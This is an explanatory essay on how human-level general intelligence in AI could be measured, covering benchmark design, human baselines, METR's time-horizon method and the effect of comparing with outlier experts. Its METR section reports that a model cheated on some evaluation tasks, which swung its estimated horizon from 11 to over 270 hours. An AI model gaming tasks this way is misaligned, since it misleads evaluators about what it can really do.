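# Can Human-Level General Intelligence Be Measured Without Human Experts or Fixed Tasks?

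## What a test of general intelligence has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system whose abilities are as broad as a person's, unlike a system that does one thing, such as play chess or read X-rays. Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The term has never had a settled definition, but nearly every version requires the system to do what a person can do or, in the strictest version, to match the best person at every task.

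Most tests of general intelligence in AI systems give every system the same list of tasks and compare the results with those of people, often specialists. Specialists are expensive and do not always agree, and a fixed list loses its value once systems have trained on its tasks or on close copies of them. These problems have led to interest in tests that do without specialists, a fixed list, or both.

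In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) made the best-known early proposal for testing machines against people. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, on almost any subject, and tries to tell which is which. A 70 per cent chance of a right identification after five minutes is often taken as Turing's criterion, but *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a personalised version of the test, points out that this figure was only a forecast for about the year 2000.

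### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. It distinguishes the phenomenon a benchmark is supposed to measure from the tasks and metric that stand in for it. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it equals the stored answer. Nobody observes the reasoning itself, so any claim about it depends on how well the word problems represent it. Psychologists call this property construct validity, and it is hard to establish when people disagree about what the phenomenon is. About a fifth of the reviewed benchmarks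 did not define their phenomenon, and nearly half of the definitions given were contested.

The tasks need more specifying than one might expect. "Find a way through a maze" sounds like one task, but it has endlessly many instances, one for every size and layout. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, writes $R(\pi,\mu)$ for the score that a system $\pi$ gets on an instance $\mu$. Since a system may do better or worse on a second try, its performance on that instance is the expected score, $\mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]$. The test's maker also has to decide how often each kind of instance turns up. If $p(\mu)$ is that frequency, the overall result is a weighted average:

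$$S(\pi)=\sum_{\mu} p(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]$$

A system's score can depend as much on how the test weights its tasks as on the system itself. A program that solves small mazes but fails on large ones might score 90% on a test that gives most of the weight to small mazes and 20% on one that gives most of it to large mazes.

In practice nobody runs every instance. Most benchmarks use a fixed task set, a list that the makers settle before the test and give to every system, whether they publish it or keep it secret. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the listed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain because they have to account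 for chance in which questions were selected. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but show no significant difference in generalized accuracy. Bias in how the questions were selected is a more serious problem than chance. For example, questions from an exam that forbids calculators contain numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, and Bean and colleagues note that a model's results on them would not predict its results on larger numbers.

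A test with several tasks needs a rule for combining the scores. Suppose system A gets 90 in mathematics and 30 in planning, while system B gets 60 in each. Their averages are equal. If mathematics counts double, A leads by 70 to 60; if only the lowest score counts, B leads by 60 to 30. The choice of rule may matter little for a narrow skill, but it comes close to defining general intelligence, because it determines how far strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

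Finally, a test has to specify the people with whom a system is compared. These people are the reference population, and their measured performance is the human baseline. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed compare models with a human baseline. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers may omit the baseline but should explain why and offer another way to interpret the score, such as the results of earlier models.

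The proposal by Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a successor to the company's Levels of AGI framework, specifies nearly every part of a test. It divides general intelligence, the phenomenon to be measured, into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. The tasks should be private, and an outside party should check them. The reference population is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who do the same tasks under the same conditions. The proposal leaves open how to combine scores within a faculty. Across faculties, the researchers present a profile rather than an average, and they pick out two landmarks, a system that beats the median person in all ten faculties and one that reaches the 99th percentile in all ten. As of March 2026, they did not yet have the full set of tasks. They found large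 gaps in the existing benchmarks for attention, learning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and social cognition.

### Rank in a population and score against a criterion

One of the two kinds of test result ranks the test-taker against a reference population, as a percentile does. IQ is the best-known example. Testers set the population's average at 100 and usually set the standard deviation at 15, so a score of 130 means that the test-taker did better than about 98% of that population. The score does not show what the test-taker can do. If everybody improved by the same amount and the testers updated their norms, every score would stay the same. *Mammals, machines and mind games. Who's the smartest?*, an article in The Conversation about intelligence tests for animals and machines, describes such scores as relative to the human population rather than absolute.

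A time of 11 seconds over 100 metres means the same however fast other runners are, whereas a runner's rank depends on them. Educators call the first kind of result criterion-referenced and the second norm-referenced. James Popham's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (ASCD, 2014) gives the example of a spelling test drawn from a list of 250 hard words. A pupil who spells 90% of the test words correctly has mastered about 90% of the list, which is a criterion-referenced score. The same pupil might be at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on how well the others spell. Popham insists that the distinction applies to how a score is read, not to the test itself, since a school can take results it collected for one purpose and tabulate them for the other.

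Each reading has a weakness when the test-taker is a machine. A rank among people cannot show further progress once a system beats everyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the best score in the sample, partly because the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. A criterion score has no such ceiling if the criterion is open-ended, as a running time is, but it can be uninformative. Burden observes that a system scoring 80% is probably better than one scoring 50%, but both may be poor if the questions were trivial.

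The population in a ranking can also consist entirely of AI models. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that such a population is a very volatile reference point, because it changes as fast as the field does.

### No human experts, no fixed tasks

A test can meet one of these demands and fail the other. *GDPval* and *FutureEval* both rely on human experts, but only *GDPval* has a fixed list of tasks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of office and professional work from the AI company OpenAI. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which come from 44 occupations. Other professionals then compared the models' work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. *FutureEval*, Metaculus' forecasting contest for AI systems, has questions about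 events that have not happened yet, and a new main tournament starts every four months. Its human baseline includes a group of hand-picked professional forecasters.

Tests without experts also divide into those with fixed tasks and those without. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of small puzzle games without instructions. A system has to work out the aim of each game and reach it in as few moves as people need. The games require no specialist knowledge, and the foundation had checked every task in the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, on a pool of more than 400 untrained participants. But the official score is based on a fixed, private set of games. Turing's game needs neither experts nor fixed tasks. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it with undergraduates and paid online participants, who asked whatever they liked for five minutes.

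| | Fixed task set | Tasks not fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | GDPval (Patwardhan and colleagues): 1,320 work tasks, with professionals as authors, graders and rivals | FutureEval (Metaculus): new forecasting questions each season, with professional forecasters in the baseline |
| No human experts | ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation): a private set of puzzle games, scored against the number of moves people take | Turing's game (Jones and Bergen): students and online participants make up their own questions |

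Requiring no experts is a much weaker demand than requiring no people. The test in the bottom right-hand cell uses neither experts nor fixed tasks, but it depends on people more than any of the others, since a person supplies every question and every verdict. It also shows that interrogators who can ask anything may neglect the abilities that a test of general intelligence is meant to measure. The language model GPT-4.5, instructed to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, passed for the human in 73% of its games. But interrogators made small talk in 61% of all games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

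### A scale and a human-level mark

A scale is a rule that gives each system a number, so that one can put systems in order. A human-level mark is the point on a scale that supposedly corresponds to human ability. Temperature illustrates the difference. A thermometer maker can mark the height of the mercury in freezing water as 0 and in boiling water as 100, divide the distance into equal steps, and start ordering lakes and ovens by temperature, all without measuring a human body. But the maker can't write "body temperature" on the glass until someone measures a body. The reading is near 37 and varies a little with the person and the hour, so the mark is really a narrow band. If that measurement was wrong, the mark is in the wrong place, but the lakes and ovens are still in the right order.

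Turing's game has the opposite problem, because it sets a pass mark but has no scale. *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*, by Rohrer, objects that a pass-or-fail result is little use for comparing systems that are nowhere near passing. Rohrer would prefer a numerical score, on which one could still set a "Turing threshold". People's position on such a scale would have to be measured, and it might be unflattering. Rohrer notes that rats sometimes weigh risk and reward better than people do, so on a scale of reward-seeking, a machine might reach the human level before it reached the level of a rat.

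Romero and colleagues recommend defining the scales first and then calibrating them to human performance. They start from 18 scales for particular demands, such as kinds of reasoning and knowledge. A language model assigns each test question a level on each scale from a written description of the levels, without seeing how anyone answered. They then redefine the levels so that a question that a fraction $p$ of the world's population would answer correctly has level $L=-\log_B p$. With $B=10$, a question that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2, and one that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. They fit $B$ separately for each scale. No one has tested the world's population, and the available results come from sources such as school assessments, so they use a language model to estimate how everyone else would have done. They tested these estimates by predicting the results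 of whole samples from those of subgroups, and report low errors for the best version. This test is stronger evidence about people like those who took the assessments than about the rest of humanity.

A test of human-level general intelligence needs a scale and a point on that scale that counts as human level. The scale might come from a formula or from the results of AI systems alone. Setting the human-level point requires measuring people at some stage, though they need not be experts.

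### Four ways people enter a test

Taking people out of the comparison does not take them out of the test. They can come in at four points:

1. As choosers of tasks. Someone decides what is worth testing and how much each part counts. In the review by Bean and colleagues, the commonest source of questions was the benchmark's own authors, who had written at least some by hand in 43.3% of cases.
2. As writers of the answer key. Someone states the right answer, or judges the work where no single answer is right. Judges differ: GDPval's expert graders agreed with one another 71% of the time.
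3. As the comparison group, whose results give a system's score its meaning.
4. As the source of the data. Exam papers, Wikipedia articles and ordinary web text are all things that people made for other purposes, and a test built from them measures ability at human material even if no person takes part in the testing.

GDPval uses experts at all four points, since its tasks also come from real work products. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that increasingly strong models could replace the human baseline, which is the third point. FutureEval involves almost no people at the second point because events settle the answers, although a person still has to word each question so that events can settle it. Legg and Hutter's measure, which scores an agent over all computable environments, replaces the person who picks the tasks with a formula that people still have to choose.

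ARC-AGI-3 is harder to classify. Its designers ban words, numbers and cultural symbols from the games, which removes most of the human data. They also apply a partly mechanical rule for novelty, under which two games are probably too alike if one program can solve both and is at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. But a studio of human developers invents the games and writes the winning condition into each. The games also assume knowledge that people already have, such as that objects persist and that things fall, and the pass mark is the number of moves people needed.

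## The case for using people as the reference

"Human-level" is a comparative term, like "waist-high", so measuring a machine alone can't show that it has reached that level. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) reviews nine definitions of AGI, six of which explicitly mention people. Legg's version is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, and OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. One of the exceptions is Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to test whether an AI system can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. That test can be run without measuring any people, but "human-level" would be an odd name for a passing result, since most people would presumably fail.

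As *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out, people are also the only example of general intelligence that test designers have. Anyone who designs a test from theory alone has to guess which abilities matter, whereas psychologists have more than a century of results on which abilities people have and how they correlate. Starting from human abilities can therefore reveal a gap in an AI system that a designer might not think to look for. When Hendrycks and colleagues worked through a list of these abilities, they found that the language model GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

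Human data also make a score easier to understand. Even people who follow the field lose track of progress when models master a benchmark and researchers replace it with a harder one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how measuring tasks by the time they take people avoids this problem, by putting tasks from very different benchmarks on one axis. Most readers can picture a job that takes a programmer an hour.

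A human standard can separate models that score about the same on other measures. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra scored an average of 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about level on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. An employer deciding which model to trust with a report would learn more from the comparison with employees than from the index.

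Researchers who accept this view have still built very different tests on it, largely because they chose different people.

### Percentiles of skilled adults

Morris and colleagues propose levels based on how well a system performs and over how wide a range of tasks. An Emerging system equals or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th and an Exceptional one the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better or worse on the rest. In September 2023, the researchers rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging overall, although they thought such models were already Competent at short essays and simple coding.

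The levels are more demanding than they look because they compare a system only with skilled adults. For English writing, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. If one adult in 50 can program, half of those programmers, or 1% of all adults, are better than the median programmer. A system rated Competent at programming would therefore be at the 99th percentile of all adults.

The reference population also changes from task to task. Nobody is skilled at most cognitive tasks, from programming and translation to accounting, so a Competent AGI would have a wider range than any individual, even if it was only average in each skill. The Superhuman level comes close to the best-per-task standard, which requires one system to match the best person at every task, with a different person for each.

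Morris and colleagues deliberately did not attach a benchmark to their levels because they think nobody can list everything a sufficiently general intelligence could do. They call instead for a "living benchmark" with an agreed procedure for adding tasks, some of them open-ended enough to need human judgement. Testers could show that a system falls short of a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Showing that it has reached the level is harder. Morris and colleagues would assume it had if it passed most of the benchmark, including tasks the testers had newly added, because any undiscovered failures would probably be too specialised to matter. They hesitate to say what share of the tasks it must pass, but they expect the figure to be very high. They would set it below 100% because individual people's abilities are uneven too.

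This is a good reason to give up a fixed task set, but it makes the human comparison more expensive. Researchers can't calculate a percentile for a new task until they have tested people on it, and under this scheme those people must have the relevant skill. The benchmark therefore needs more specialists as it grows.

### A well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues define an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They explicitly exclude the pooled knowledge and skills of all such adults from this standard. To specify what one such adult can do, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a map of human mental abilities. Psychologists derived it mainly from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together across people. The theory groups several narrow abilities under each broad one, such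 as visual processing. The researchers take ten domains from it and give each a weight of 10% in an AGI Score, on which 100% means AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
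| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Keep track of a short list while it changes | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what somebody said yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
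| Speed | React to a signal; copy text quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The total hides large differences between domains. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They also acknowledge that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would drop from 57% to about 51%, and if only the weakest domain counted, it would be zero.

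The 57% is also a 2025 model's score, so it is weak evidence of how far AI has come since. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The framework specifies tasks without tying them to particular data sets. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time, though two graders may reach different totals. The framework therefore partly removes the need for both experts and a fixed task set. But it doesn't require anyone to give the same tests to a sample of well-educated adults before scoring a machine. Instead, the researchers used CHC theory to help them describe the adult in the definition.

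Morris and colleagues had already raised the concern that a psychological test validated on people may lack construct validity for machines. For example, the number of digits a person can repeat from memory is a fair sign of their working memory, which they also need for mental arithmetic and for following an argument. A ten-line program can repeat a million digits and do nothing else, so its score on the same test isn't evidence of any broader ability.

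Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by testing many narrow abilities separately, so that a strength in one area is less likely to mask a weakness in another. They use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds that use a system's strengths to compensate for its weaknesses. For example, developers may give a model a very large context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) to make up for its lack of long-term memory, or a search engine to make up for unreliable recall. The researchers also advise rewording questions to detect models that have trained on them, and they usually treat success on a particular data set as necessary but not sufficient.

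These precautions are sensible and should catch a good deal of cramming, but they do not show that abilities that correlate in people also correlate in machines. Factor analyses of AI scores can test that.

A list of human abilities can also include things that have little to do with intelligence in a machine. One of the speed tests is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds, and it accounts for 1% of the AGI Score. It seems strange that a system could excel at everything else and still fall just short of AGI because it is slow with a mouse. The best reply is that the score measures how fully a system covers the abilities of a capable person, which include using a mouse quickly. This reply defends the score as a measure of human-level ability, but not as a measure of intelligence in general.

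Google DeepMind's 2026 framework also starts from human abilities, but a representative sample of adults would take the same tests as the AI systems. A system's result could then be compared with the distribution of the adults' scores. This is better than relying on a description of what adults can do, because the designers' description can be wrong.

It also sets a very different standard from the company's earlier levels. The median person in a general sample may hardly be able to do a specialised task, whereas the median skilled adult does it for a living. The larger sample does not help with the digit problem, however, because knowing exactly how people perform on a test does not establish what the test measures in a machine.

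### Measuring tasks by human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that would take a person two hours.

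METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, gives them the tasks and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if two people finish in 2 hours and 8 hours, the task counts as 4 hours long. People who fail do not affect the figure. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. It then runs each AI agent (a model with tools and software that let it work through many steps) six times on every task, and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

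$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\alpha(\log h-\log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\alpha$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. When a task is as long as the horizon, $\log h-\log t$ is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so the model has a 50% chance of success.

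Suppose a model has $h=2$ hours and $\alpha=0.6$, with logarithms to base 2. Each doubling of the task's length then subtracts 0.6 from the number inside $\sigma$. The model's predicted success rate is 65% on one-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks, 35% on four-hour tasks and 14% on sixteen-hour tasks. It reaches 80% on tasks of about 24 minutes.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely among tasks of around that length, rather than being close to 50% on each. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

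The main attraction of this scale is its range. Second Thoughts notes that the original study combined tasks that take people a second with tasks that take them eight hours. That let METR place GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same graph as models that write complex programs.

But the range has an upper limit, because locating $h$ requires tasks both shorter and longer than $h$. By early 2026, few tasks remained that the best models failed. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

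Near the ceiling, an analyst's small decisions have large effects. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports correcting a mistake in regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. The choice of tasks can matter even more. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite and new test software in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%.

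The choice of how to score cheating caused the widest spread in estimates. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. Metavert reports that METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It adds tasks far longer than the original ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

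Human baselines are harder to collect for long tasks. Three successful attempts at a week-long task take about three weeks of a specialist's time, and failed attempts cost money too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimates. An expert's estimate of how long a task would take is a weaker human baseline than a measured time.

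The update also includes work that requires judgement, and the models did much worse on it. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A program can check whether code runs, but METR needed its own researchers to decide whether an evaluation was good. METR depends more on experts as it moves towards the open-ended tasks that Morris and colleagues wanted.

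### Who was timed

A task has no fixed length, because the time it takes depends on who does it. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and Ernest Davis praise the care that went into METR's tasks but call the graph's premise flawed, objecting mainly to its use of human time. METR's data lists an average expert time of 23 hours and 37 minutes for one task, a program to process payments across time zones and currencies. Somebody who had built such a system the week before would surely need much less time.

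Kwa and colleagues at METR found that the people they hired took several times as long as a codebase's maintainers, who already knew the code well, to resolve the same issues. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours.

If hired people take $k$ times as long as maintainers on every task, timing maintainers instead would replace each $t$ with $t/k$, and the fitted curve would give a horizon of $h/k$. With $k=5$, a two-hour horizon would shrink to 24 minutes. The human-level mark would move, but every model's horizon would shrink by the same factor, so the models' order and the doubling time would stay the same. In practice $k$ will vary, because familiarity with the code must help more with some tasks than with others, so the trend could change too.

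Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's timings come from a very small and biased sample of its researchers' peers. The group is certainly narrow. Its members have about five years' relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR is open about this, and a narrow group can still serve as a reference if readers know which group it is. The small sample is a more serious problem, because one unusually fast or slow person can change a task's recorded length.

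In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% success is a low bar and that the tasks are all about software. METR replies that the trend at 80% success is very similar, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short. METR largely accepts the point about software, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

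Results on other task sets confirm that a time horizon depends on both the model and the tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to a different benchmark and puts GPT-5's horizon at 14.5 hours, about six times METR's estimate of 2 hours and 17 minutes.

Data from real work can also lower the figure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. In October they succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Placing each group at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale and drawing METR's curve through the two points gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. Two points are a thin basis for a curve, but this estimate is far below a working week. The same calculation for March, when the rates were 23% and 13%, gives about 50 minutes,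 which implies a doubling time of about five months. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that METR's graph badly overstates what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening.

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run its models. METR's tasks, by contrast, are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Some of the gap may also come from differences in the people. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the company's code, they might do in an hour what would take one of METR's contractors several hours.

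## Which people? The problem of comparison with outlier experts

METR's contractors and OpenAI's researchers are all skilled professionals, yet comparing a model with one group instead of the other could change its apparent time horizon severalfold. The choice matters even more when the comparison is with outlier experts, people far better at a task than nearly everyone else. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human" is an ill-defined point of comparison because people differ so much in development, schooling, culture and access to tools. It concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition. That goes too far, since testers can always state which people they mean. But when testers don't, the standard tends to rise, sometimes to a level that no person has ever reached.

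### How "a human" becomes the best human at everything

Many definitions of AGI require a system that can do anything a human can do, but "a human" can mean one particular person or anyone at all. If it means anyone at all, the system must be able to both prove theorems in number theory and interpret between Finnish and Korean, because one person can do the first and another can do the second. If it must also do these tasks as well as people do, it has to be compared with the best person at each task rather than with an ordinary person.

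Write $a_j$ for the system's score at task $j$, and $h_{ij}$ for the score of person $i$ at the same task. The system matches an individual if there is some person $i$ for whom $a_j \ge h_{ij}$ at every task. The best-per-task standard is much harder to meet:

$$a_j \ge \max_i h_{ij} \quad \text{for every task } j$$

Here the maximum can come from a different person for each task, so the system is compared with an imaginary person who plays chess like the world champion and diagnoses illness like the best doctor alive.

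In *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault think that defining AGI as matching the best person at each task helps explain why so many benchmarks report a single figure for "human performance". Under that definition, the best person's score is the natural threshold, and people start to call it the human score. Even those who reject the definition still talk as if there were one such number. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault would call a system that matched the best person at each task a weak form of superintelligence.

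Critics of the outlier-expert standard argue that people are the main examples of general intelligence, so a definition that excludes most people must define something else. They also think the standard misleads the public about progress. For example, a commentator can describe AGI as a human-level milestone, then call it distant because current systems cannot do what Einstein did, even though almost no other person can do it.

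Defenders reply that most of the interesting things humanity does are things few people can do. They add that readers who have spent years hearing that AGI might be dangerous will assume anything called AGI can do those things too. Critics answer that such warnings are usually about superintelligence, which already has its own name.

The defenders have a good reason for measuring the top of the human range, but that doesn't make the top "human-level". Yampolskiy (2021) points out in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* that an AI can be dangerous if it is superior to people in just a few strategic domains. Someone worried about engineered viruses needs to compare a model with the best virologists, but can ignore its accounting skills.

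### A worked example with ten skills

A standard much lower than the best-per-task standard also excludes most people if they must meet it on every skill. Suppose a test covers ten skills, and a person passes by scoring above the median on all ten. Half the population scores above the median on each skill, so if the skills are independent, the share that passes the test is $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 person in 1,024.

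In reality, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that every pair of skills correlates at 0.5. One can model a person's score on skill $i$ as the sum of a general part $G$, which is the same for all skills, and a specific part $E_i$:

$$X_i=\frac{G+E_i}{\sqrt{2}}$$

$G$ and the $E_i$ are independent draws from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Since $G$ accounts for half the variance of each score, any two scores correlate at 0.5.

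The median score is zero, so a person is above the median on skill $i$ when $G+E_i>0$, which is the same as $G>-E_i$. The curve is symmetrical around zero, so $-E_i$ is just another draw from the same curve as $G$. Being above the median on all $n$ skills therefore means that $G$ is the largest of $n+1$ independent draws, namely $G$ itself and $-E_1,\dots,-E_n$. Each draw has the same chance of being the largest, so the probability is

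$$P=\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With ten skills, 1 person in 11 passes. With a hundred skills, it is 1 in 101.

The same model works for stricter thresholds, though the answer is less neat. The top 1% of a bell curve begins 2.33 standard deviations above the average, so a person with general part $g$ is in the top 1% on a skill when $E_i > 2.33\sqrt{2}-g$, or about $3.29-g$. Averaging over all values of $g$ gives

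$$P=\int \varphi(g)\,\Phi(g-3.29)^{10}\,dg$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of it that lies below $x$. The result is about 1 in 106,000.

| Standard | Skills independent | Every pair correlates at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median on all ten | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
| Top 1% on all ten | 1 in 100 billion billion | about 1 in 106,000 |

In a population of 8 billion, about 76,000 people would pass the top-1% test in the correlated case, and almost certainly nobody would in the independent case.

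Burnell and colleagues' two landmarks are nearly the same as these standards. If people's scores on the ten faculties correlate at around 0.5, roughly ten people in eleven would miss the median landmark. The median landmark is a reasonable thing to look for in a machine, but a system that just misses it should not be described as less capable than a typical person.

Many more people pass if the rule allows exceptions. In the correlated model, $G$ is equally likely to have any rank among the eleven draws, so a person is equally likely to be above the median on any number of skills from zero to ten. If passing requires at least eight skills out of ten, 3 people in 11 pass. If it requires at least six, 5 in 11 do. Morris and colleagues' "most tasks" rule therefore fits people much better than a rule that allows no exceptions.

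In the model, the best-per-task standard also lies well above any one person. If each skill is scored on the IQ scale, where the average is 100, the best of a million people at any one skill scores about 173, so the composite scores about 173 on all ten. The person with the highest average across the ten skills averages about 154 if the skills correlate at 0.5, and about 123 if they are independent.

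### What people can work out

Perhaps the trouble comes from counting skills at all. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks of AGI as the ability to figure out how to do unfamiliar things, rather than as knowing how to do many things. In *Foom and Doom 1: Brain in a Box in a Basement*, he describes humanity as 8 billion copies of basically one brain design, and says that a copy that wants to take up industrial design can figure it out. On this view, a nurse who has never written a program is still a general intelligence, because she could learn to.

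Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, argue for separating a system's capacity from its exposure to the material. We wouldn't call a competent adult unintelligent for failing questions on a subject they had never encountered. A benchmark score mixes capacity with exposure, so a high or low score may only reflect whether the training data covered the subject.

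If AGI is defined by the ability to learn, most people qualify again, but people also differ in how well they learn. Given a short explanation of calculus, a gifted person might be able to solve a differential equation, but most people would not. Byrnes's own example, in the FAQ *Artificial General Intelligence*, is at the extreme end of the range. It is an AI that can take seed capital and found a company as skilfully as the most competent remote-only chief executive on Earth. Byrnes has explained that a similar example, an AI that builds a company with a billion dollars a year in revenue, shows what AI cannot yet do and is not part of the definition. That is reasonable, but anyone who turns the definition into a test has to decide how hard the new things should be and how quickly the system must learn them, which again requires choosing which people to compare it with.

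Yampolskiy, by contrast, does not treat people as examples of general intelligence. He imagines a company that announces a human-level AI which can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number, and explains that most people can't either. For Yampolskiy, an agent is general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, and people fall well short of this. For instance, software can tell from a photograph of someone's retina whether that person smokes, but people cannot. He borrows another example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon scrambled their order, even in infancy, the brain would never learn to see as well as it normally does, although the fibres would still carry the same information.

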